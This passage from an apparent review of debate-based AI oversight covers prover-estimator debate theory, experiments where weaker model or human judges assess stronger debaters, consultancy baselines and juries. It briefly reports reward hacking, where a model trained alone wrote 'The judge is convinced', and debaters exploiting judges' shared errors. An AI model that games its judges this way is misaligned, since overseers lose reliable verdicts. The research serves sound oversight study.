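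Alice gains nothing from the first draw, because it comes out "no" and she said "yes", and nothing from the consistency test, because Bob is consistent. She must then pick a subclaim and challenge its 0.99. If she calls it too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Calling it too high also averages to zero. None of Bob's 100 answers looks wrong to her, even though he doesn't know where the flaw is. If she had admitted at the start that the claim was false, she would have received the initial reward.

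However, Bob needs to know whatever Alice knows. If she secretly knew which subclaim was false, she could choose it, say that Bob's estimate of 0.99 was too high, and gain 0.99. The proof therefore lets Bob's computation use Alice's strategy. This again assumes that the debaters are about equally capable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, called *soundness*. For any strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from gaining much by answering wrongly and needs only moderately more computation than hers. In this strategy, Bob gives probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. It adjusts his probabilities whenever some test based on Alice's abilities can distinguish them from the correct answers, and shows that a limited number of adjustments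 is enough.

Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the correct answers. It proves that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training would still have to find it. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, since he may have to give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A split into 100 subclaims has about 10³⁰ combinations. Bob can manage in the example only because his whole answer fits in one sentence, so in general each split would have to be small.

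### Why some true claims fail as well

Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true, and so is the main claim. Bob can give the same reply. Each of his probabilities for the subclaims is wrong by only 0.01, but his probability for the main claim is wrong by 1.

*ρ-stability* (ρ is the Greek letter rho) measures how much small errors can add up in this way. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the resulting probability for the main claim is within ρ × ε of the truth. In this example, errors of 0.01 can add up to an error of 1, so ρ must be at least 100, and 100 is enough. The true claim therefore fails the stability condition. The false version is much more stable, with ρ = 1, because Bob could only judge it true by being equally wrong about its one false subclaim.

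The trainers choose ρ in advance, and it sets the size of the rewards. With one split, the initial reward is 1/ρ². The table shows how much Alice receives on average when she asserts the true claim.

| Protocol set for | Bob admits that the claim is true | Bob says exactly one subclaim is false |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| ρ = 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

When ρ is 2, Bob does better by doubting the claim, because he loses 0.25 if he admits it is true and only 0.01 if he doubts it. The protocol then rejects a true claim, even if both debaters know it is true. When ρ is 100, Bob does better by being honest, but Alice's reward for a correct answer is only one ten-thousandth, which is hard to learn from.

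The guarantee for an honest Alice is called *completeness*. If she can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up, and all her splits are ρ-stable, she receives at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, where d is the number of splits along the path. This holds however Bob plays and however much computing power he has. If Bob lies about the main claim, he must either keep lying until human judgement exposes him or return to the truth and contradict his earlier number. Alice then collects a reward that outweighs her earlier losses, because rewards grow from round to round.

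Soundness has a matching formula. Bob can limit Alice's average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η that he can shrink by using more computation. If Alice always answers correctly and the conditions for completeness hold, she can get the full 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If she is wrong on a tenth of the questions, she can get at most nine tenths of that, plus η. These are averages over many questions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the better answer wins every debate.

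The formulas also show what stability saves. If Bob picked subclaims at random in ordinary recursive debate, with ten per split and six splits, he would reach a single hidden flaw about once in a million debates. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed to get a useful signal grows as ρᵈ, which is 64 if ρ is 2. (This leaves out a constant factor, so 64 is not an estimate of how many debates a real system would need.)

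Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety, because soundness doesn't depend on it. If Alice makes an unstable argument for a false claim, Bob can still beat it. Without stability, however, some true answers earn no worthwhile reward. In principle, the trainers can notice this because Alice's average reward stays below the guaranteed amount, but that signal is reliable only if Bob is playing well.

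### Why the prover has to commit first

Only one of the two guarantees requires Alice to commit to her strategy first. An honest Alice can use the same strategy against any Bob, so she loses nothing by committing early. But the proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly checking what Alice would do, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed.

The appropriate solution is therefore a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the other will respond as well as it can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if Alice leads, and the conditions on her knowledge and on stability hold for nearly all questions, she answers nearly all of them correctly at every approximate equilibrium. For training, they suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.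 Otherwise, she could be rewarded for a false argument that Bob had not yet learned to doubt.

### A correction, and where stable arguments might come from

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint. Stability originally limited the effect of small changes in each subclaim's *conditional* probability, given the answers to the subclaims before it. It now limits the effect of small changes in each subclaim's *marginal* probability, without conditioning on those answers.

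In Bob's reply to the 100 true subclaims, each marginal probability is 0.99, which is only slightly wrong. But he also says that exactly one subclaim is false, so if the first 99 are true, the last has a conditional probability of 0, which is completely wrong. The corrected condition covers this reply, while a condition that considered only small changes in conditional probabilities would not. The corrected condition therefore rules out arguments that Bob could undermine by slightly doubting each of many subclaims.

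Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence can meet the corrected condition. Suppose a conclusion holds as long as most of 99 studies are sound, and all of them are. The conclusion fails only if at least 50 studies are wrong. If Bob gives each study a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of faulty studies is 0.99, so he can give the conclusion at most a 0.99/50 chance of failing, or about 2%. That makes ρ just under 2, compared with 100 when every subclaim has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the sensitivity analysis in a scientific review, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. For software, Alice would provide many tests of her program, so that Bob could doubt any one of them and still find the program likely to work.

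Making arguments stable this way means that safety again depends on the pieces of evidence being sufficiently independent, which the protocol doesn't check. If 60 of the 99 studies use the same faulty data, the vote may support a false conclusion. Trainers would have to establish independence some other way.

Stability is also hard to achieve for the questions that first exposed the problem. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe were long, and a single error in any of many places could undermine them, so a protocol with a low ρ would probably reject many of them too. Mathematical proofs are fragile in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debate only the claims that rest on evidence. They don't know how many important questions have neither a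 stable argument nor a formal proof.

No experimental test of prover-estimator debate appears to have been published by October 2026. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report none, but they recommend giving the two debaters different roles and taking Bob's estimates from repeated answers or from the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible next words. An experiment would have to show that a trained Bob gives sensible probabilities for claims he can't settle, and that a trained Alice learns to find stable arguments when she is right.

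## When a debate helps a weaker judge

The theorems apply to judges who follow a fixed rule and debaters who play close to optimally. Experiments with available models and people test whether reading a debate makes a judge more likely to give the right verdict. Researchers choose questions with known answers and put the judge at a disadvantage, either by using a weaker model than the debaters or by withholding a text that the debaters can read. They then compare the judge's accuracy after debate with several baselines.

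In direct answering, the judge sees only the question and the possible answers. This measures what the judge already knows, plus the effect of guessing, which is right half the time when there are two options. If the experimenters have withheld a text from the judge, they can also test the judge with the text, which shows roughly the best result any debate about it could achieve. In consultancy, a stronger model helps the judge without an opponent. If debate beats direct answering but not consultancy, the judge has gained from hearing an expert, and adding an opponent has not helped.

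### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The first experiments used people as debaters and judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one convincing argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text then chose between the answers, and the arguments didn't help them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well with the arguments as without them.

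In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the text from the judge and introduced the consultancy baseline. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that debate worked in that experiment with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) showed in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate between models can help a weaker judge. They used hard questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and paired the right answer to each question with the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another call to a model picked the most persuasive. Debaters could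 quote the story, and a program marked quotations as verified if they matched the text. A lone consultant got 300 words a turn and each of the two debaters got 150, so the judge read the same amount either way.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |

The human judges were 21 people who had passed a training phase, and they answered 47 questions. The last figure in their row comes from an earlier group of readers on similar questions, and Khan and colleagues expect it to be somewhat low for their own study. Debate improved on unaided judgement by 28 points for both kinds of judge. It also beat consultancy by 22 points for the model and 10 for people, and stayed ahead for model judges on a larger set of 400 questions.

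Khan and colleagues ran the debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments lowered its accuracy because they gave the debater defending the wrong answer a chance to explain away the evidence. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because that debater could lie more easily. This suggests that the gain from debate came from the quotations, which gave the judge relevant parts of a story it didn't have. When human judges reached the wrong verdict after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

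Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct, and the judge couldn't tell. The debaters' only advantage over the judge in their study was access to the text. A more capable system may reason better than its overseer, and giving the overseer quotations doesn't make up for that difference.

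### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues extended the test to nine tasks, with 128 questions for each. Three worked like the story questions, with an article that only the debaters could read. Five others covered mathematics, science, logic and common misconceptions. In these, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and its only disadvantage was being less capable. The ninth combined text and images. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and consultants, and four models of varying strength served as judges.

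When the article was hidden, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than when answering directly. When nothing was hidden, the results were mixed. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than alone, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 27). Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse after reading debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly.

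So the experiments up to 2024 mixed two ways debate can help. It can pass on evidence that the judge lacks, and it did this well on the story questions. It can also help the judge check a claim when everything relevant is already in view, but the evidence for this was weak. This second use matters more for supervision, because the person who reads a model's code usually has all of the code. Elasky and colleagues likewise attribute some of the earlier gains to retrieving evidence, and cite the Parrish experiments as further support for the view that debate helps less when the passage is visible.

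Kenton and colleagues looked at 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong, half of them from a logic task. In that task, the judge reads statements such as "Fae is a cat" and must decide which chain of reasoning from them is valid. In 11 of the 12 logic failures, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw.

They suggest that training may be partly responsible. Developers tune and test models on answering questions directly, so judging a debate is a less familiar task. Training judges on debates might help, but they didn't test this.

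### Making a consultant defend the wrong answer

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, including those where no information was hidden from the judge. This is weaker support for debate than it seems, because in the consultancy experiments of both Khan et al. and Kenton et al., the experimenters assigned the answer the consultant argued for, and it was wrong half the time.

If the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, a judge who believes everything the consultant says will be right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead defends the answer it would have given anyway, the same judge will be right as often as the consultant is. On the tasks with nothing hidden, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly 84% of the time, so this judge would score 84% without being any better at checking. Assigning answers removes the consultant's own knowledge from the result, so a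 debate that beats such a consultancy may do so only because the experimenter made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Khan and colleagues assigned the consultant's answer so that the judge would start with even odds in consultancy, as it does in debate when two debaters take opposite sides. Kenton and colleagues assigned it to simulate the worst case in training, where raters can't tell right from wrong and the model learns to argue for whatever they will accept. The danger in that case is a consultant that defends a false answer. But a test with assigned answers measures how a judge copes with a consultant that is unreliable by design, not whether an opponent adds anything to honest advice.

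Kenton and colleagues therefore also compared open versions of the two formats, by selecting the consultancies in which the model was defending the answer it would have chosen. In the matching debates, one debater defended its own choice and the other had to oppose it. Consultancy now did better than debate overall on the hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

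The overall scores don't show a difference that matters for training. In open consultancy, the judge was as convinced by a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as by one that had chosen the right one. In open debate, it rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also some right ones. Some of those mistaken rejections may come from the rules, which required the opponent to attack the chosen answer even when it would have agreed with it. Kenton and colleagues proposed letting both debaters defend the same answer.

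Debate can also be compared with double consultancy, in which the judge hears a separate case for each answer and the advocates don't respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes this baseline. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points in both cases, but hearing both sides accounted for 8.7 of those points on the easier questions and 5.3 on the harder ones. The exchange between the debaters accounts for at most the remaining 0.3 and 3.7 points.

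### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues (May 2026) used a fairer baseline to test debate in which the judge sees the whole problem and solution and decides only whether the solution is correct. They compared the proposer-critic format from the meeting-program example with open consultancy on the same solutions, so no model had to defend an answer it would otherwise reject.

The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program is correct if it passes the hidden tests, and a puzzle solution is correct if it matches the hidden grid exactly.

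Simple accuracy would be misleading here. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all of them is 70% accurate but catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore report *macro-F1*. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they compute *precision*, the share of those verdicts that are right, and *recall*, the share of solutions deserving that verdict that received it. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores.

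The judge who accepts everything has an F1 of 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge who accepts 60 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 faulty ones is 80% accurate, only 10 points better than the first judge. But its macro-F1 is 0.76, because it can tell correct solutions from faulty ones.

The table gives the results for the five pairs of models. Each solve rate is how often a model solved the tasks by itself. The gain is the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval.

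| Debater and judge | Task | Solve rates | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

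Debate helped on three pairings and made no measurable difference on the other two, where the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points. For the first pairing, 7.3 points is a safer estimate of the gain than 14.0, because about half of the original gain came from a prompt that lowered the judge's score in consultancy, the baseline. That prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace through the program itself. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy and barely changed in debate. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so the gains there may also depend on the wording.

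On the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower after debate than after consultancy, while the share of right answers they rejected was about the same. A proposer's explanation made judges more likely to accept a solution whether or not it was right, but the critic gave them a specific reason to reject it, such as an input on which the program fails.

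Opus 4.5 partly departs from this pattern. When it saw only the proposed solution, it tended to reject correct ones. When it also saw the critic's first statement, it accepted 33 points more of the correct solutions, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. The same addition led the Qwen judge to accept 35 points fewer of the wrong solutions. The critic can therefore correct a tendency to reject correct solutions or a tendency to accept wrong ones, depending on which mistakes the judge makes without help.

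These results depend on a reliable answer key. In earlier runs on another coding benchmark, BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of wrong programs after debate and 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced this to errors in the benchmark. In one task, the description included both the first and last day of a range, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. An automated review found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. This is one reason Elasky and colleagues chose code and puzzles with better checks. Their results may not carry over to research plans or essays, which have no answer key.

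### What the critic must know and the judge must do

Debate can fail even when the debaters are better at checking solutions than at producing them. Debaters in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, had this advantage. They solved 60 to 74% of the tasks and judged 76 to 91% of proposed solutions correctly.

Elasky and colleagues found that the results matched a different gap, the one between the critic's macro-F1 and the judge's when the judge saw the solution without any arguments. The critic scored clearly higher on the three pairings where debate helped. It scored slightly lower than the judge on the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points higher on the small Qwen pairing, so those two judges had little to gain from their critics.

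They also tested this by replacing only the judge, swapping Qwen for the larger model that was already playing the critic. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, the gain fell to 1.9 points and was no longer significant. This is better evidence than the comparison across pairings, where model families and tasks changed too.

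The second condition is that the judge checks what the critic says. If the critic claims that a program fails on a certain list of meetings, the judge can work through that list, or it can treat the critic's disagreement as evidence without checking the claim. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of judges' explanations of correct verdicts to see which they did. On the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 88% of cases in both full formats. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases in consultancy but only 31% after a debate, apparently because it relied on the critic instead.

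For the small Qwen judge, checking fell from 67% to 53%, which is hard to distinguish from sampling error because each rate is uncertain by 10 points or more. The drop was clearer when neither side spoke after its opening, from 61% with the solution alone to 25% with the critic's opening added.

These data can't show whether either condition alone would be enough, because both held in the same three pairings and both failed in the other two. The three pairings where both held were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues therefore call their explanation a hypothesis that fits five cases. They recommend testing both conditions on the intended task before using debate to score a model's work.

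On the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after debate came within 3 points of the critic's own, so using the critic's verdict directly would have worked about as well for these tasks. The judge matters more if the critic can't be trusted, for instance because training has rewarded it for winning. This experiment didn't examine that case.

### Why later rounds added nothing

Elasky and colleagues also gave the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement, without rebuttals. On the three successful pairings, the judge did as well as with the full debate, and the two formats produced the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. On the two Qwen pairings, they also tried adding a second consultant instead of a critic, with each consultant independently writing and defending a solution. This made no significant difference to the larger judge and lowered the smaller judge's macro-F1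 by 5.6 points.

Long exchanges also helped little in earlier experiments. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and people in their experiment who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript.

This contrasts with the theory, in which the later moves matter most because they narrow a large dispute to one small step. But in these experiments the judges read whole transcripts, and no rule made the debaters divide a claim and follow the disputed part. The results therefore suggest that an ordinary debate works mainly as a second opinion from a capable critic. They don't show whether narrowing would help on problems too large for the judge to check even after a good objection. For scoring single answers, Elasky and colleagues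 suggest using only a solution, one critique and a verdict, which takes less compute. They leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training, which a later section covers.

### As the gap grows

Even if the critic must know more than the judge, a larger difference in ability doesn't necessarily make debate more useful, because the judge also has to follow the objection. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debate even when the debaters had an article it couldn't see. When the debaters had no extra information, it did better answering alone.

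More persuasive debaters helped the stronger judges. Khan and colleagues found that selecting arguments for persuasiveness raised accuracy in debate, because the side defending the truth benefited more, but lowered it in consultancy. Kenton and colleagues found a much smaller effect in the same direction in debate. On tasks with visible information, they found little difference between stronger and weaker debaters.

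Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as this gap widens. They used *Elo ratings*, a system from chess that turns the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. A player rated d points below the opponent has a 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) chance, which is 50% when the ratings are equal and 1 in 11, or about 9%, when the player is 400 points behind.

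Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Engels and colleagues estimated separate ratings for its skill as a debater and as a judge, using three-round debates on 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three datasets, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but debater ratings hardly changed with general rating. Engels and colleagues expected the debater result, since each debate pits one debater against another and only one can be right. On the fourth dataset, neither judge nor debater ratings changed much with general rating.

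They used these trends to estimate how often *nested oversight* succeeds, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For a total gap of 400 points in general rating, with the best number of steps, they estimated that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time, falling towards 50% as the gap grows. Picking a side at random also succeeds 50% of the time, so debate would add almost nothing at this gap.

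Their estimates for three other oversight games, including one where a model looks for hidden malicious code, range from 9.4% to 13.5%. Random play almost never wins those games, so debate's higher figure is not evidence that debate is safer. The 51.7% is also an extrapolation, because the models in the debate experiment spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, and the calculation assumes that the fitted trends continue beyond that range.

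## How judges' prior beliefs and biases affect the verdict

A majority vote among judges reduces only the errors they don't share. If eleven judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. But if a false belief leads all of them to the wrong answer on the same 30% of questions, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, no matter how many judges vote.

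A shared false belief does more damage in a debate than in an ordinary test, because the debaters choose what the judge has to decide. If an argument has a million possible endpoints and the judge is wrong about 1% of them, the judge will probably be right about one picked at random. But a dishonest debater who can predict the judge's mistakes has up to 10,000 endpoints to aim for and needs to reach only one. Training can unintentionally teach a debater to do this, which is a form of reward hacking. (In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained without an opponent began to write lines such as "The judge is convinced".) *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the same point about research done by AI systems, where optimisation leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

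The model judges in experiments by Elasky and colleagues tended to err by accepting wrong solutions. Such errors made up at least 70% of the judge's mistakes in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and format. If the mistakes had been random, most would have been rejections of correct solutions, because most of the solutions were correct.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sketches a protocol that tolerates some bias. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which. Bob, the debater trying to refute Alice, may overrule the human answer on that share of questions, so Alice can win only with an argument that holds even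 if those answers are wrong.

It is hard to say which questions the share refers to. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters ask them strange questions that mostly fall within that 1%. A commenter on the post raised the opposite worry, that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few questions that matter to the dispute and so defeat true claims too.

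Another possible remedy is to choose judges who don't share the same mistakes. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue on theoretical grounds that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk, though a bigger jury whose members share a bias would not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise this argument and test several kinds of jury. They also test whether a debate can correct a single judge who starts with a false belief.

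### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft. They first asked each participant a general question, for instance whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They used the answers to form groups in which about half the people held the true view and half the false one.

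Each participant then chose between two statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a supersonic airliner will tend to choose the second.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated for three rounds, each arguing for one of the two statements. They could use at most 100 words a turn and had no information about the participant's views. In the supersonic debate, one debater pointed to Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants had no verified quotations, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. After reading the debate, they chose again.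 In the consultancy version, one copy of Opus 4.5 argued for a statement the researchers had assigned, and the judge could question it.

| Format | General view at the start | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
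| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall rise in accuracy after debate is significant (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests): 19 people switched to the true statement and 4 switched away from it. The rise is not significant in either half of the group alone. The judges were still unreliable after the debate. Those who began with the false general view were wrong more often than right, and 92 people guessing at random would score 57.6% or better about one time in eleven.

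Two more groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and answered again before going on to a discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, and neither rise was significant. Combining all 324 readers gives a rise from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the truth and 25 away from it. This is better evidence that debate helps than the result from the first group alone, but it puts the gain nearer to 10 points than to 16. (Carro and colleagues count 507 human decisions in all, although the group sizes implied by their results add up to 493.)

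Consultancy changed a larger share of minds, 34 out of 80, but 18 of those people moved away from the truth and 16 towards it. That is roughly the split one would expect if the consultant defends the wrong statement half the time. People's average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human accuracy and consultancy does not. They base this on two separate before-and-after comparisons, but a rise in one group with no rise in another doesn't establish that the formats differ. A rough test of the difference between the gains, using the published counts, gives p ≈ 0.03 with the main debate group and p ≈ 0.10 with all 324 readers. Neither figure is corrected for multiple tests. The main debate group also began ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

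They also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, against 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The p-value for the comparison with guessing is 1.0, which makes the result look worse than it is because the correction for multiple tests multiplies p-values and caps them at 1. The uncorrected value is about 0.14, which is still not significant.

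The experiment doesn't settle whether the benefit transfers. These people did about as well as those who answered the question they had just read about, which supports transfer. But the data are also compatible with their doing 13 points worse, which would cancel most of the main group's gain.

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had already run a similar study on COVID-19 and climate change, where people probably hold firmer views. They too separated judges with mainstream beliefs from sceptics. Carro and colleagues report that debate did better than consultancy in that study, but that Rahman's human judges gained less than their own. This could be because firm beliefs are harder to shift or because Rahman's judges started from higher accuracy, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

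### Model judges that already know the facts

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to model judges. The table shows the results for six that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
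| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Gemma, a much smaller model, fell to about the level of guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Carro and colleagues did report a direct comparison of the two formats for this judge, and found no significant difference.

Their explanation is that the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data. A person who has never heard of Concorde can learn about it from the debate, but if a model already has the facts, the debate can only reinforce its answer or mislead it. This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which debate worked best when it supplied information that the judge lacked.

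To study false beliefs in models, Carro and colleagues wrote them into the judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold the false general view, was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same instruction, went from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the judge was told both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false view may have been following the first instruction, which is different from a person failing to give up a belief.

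### Juries and votes

In its research agenda, AISI asks whether human ratings would improve if developers pooled several raters, weighted their ratings by confidence or let them talk first. Carro and colleagues tried all of these. After the fact, they formed 72 juries of three people who had read the same debate, and compared each jury's vote before the debate with its vote afterwards. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% with a simple majority vote, and from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence.

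Most of that 19-point rise comes from the debate rather than the vote. Individual judges were right 58.6% of the time after a debate, and three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time by majority vote. Weighting votes by confidence then produced two more correct verdicts among the 72 juries. Such weighting makes sense only when more confident judges are more accurate. That was true after debates, where judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, but consultancy raised confidence without improving accuracy.

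Even with weighting, juries in which most members began with the false general view reached the right verdict only 44.4% of the time. Discussion didn't improve accuracy either. After reading the debate, groups of two to four people discussed the question for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Shared mistakes are a worse problem for juries of models. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible jury of three from a set of five small models that judged whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 89.55%, because the strongest judges mostly got the same cases wrong. Carro and colleagues built juries from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed a one-vote majority to hold either the true or the false view. Voting after the debate brought no significant gain, and juries of seven did no better than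 juries of three.

They also let the models discuss the case, and counted how often a judge in the minority changed its answer.

| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges who were right gave way more often than judges who were wrong. In the diverse panels, which drew on five models, this was reversed, although the difference between uniform and diverse panels is statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered theirs from 49.0% to 44.0%. (A later section discusses why models abandon their answers in discussion.)

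These results give some support for diverse juries, but Carro and colleagues call them preliminary. The judges in the diverse panels had different personas as well as different underlying models, so either could explain the results. The experiment didn't test a diverse panel of models that votes without discussion, which would be the most direct way to see whether their errors cancel. The debaters also argued for fixed statements rather than searching for a claim that would fool the jury. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider that worst case crucial, since a trained debater would look for any mistakes the jurors still share.

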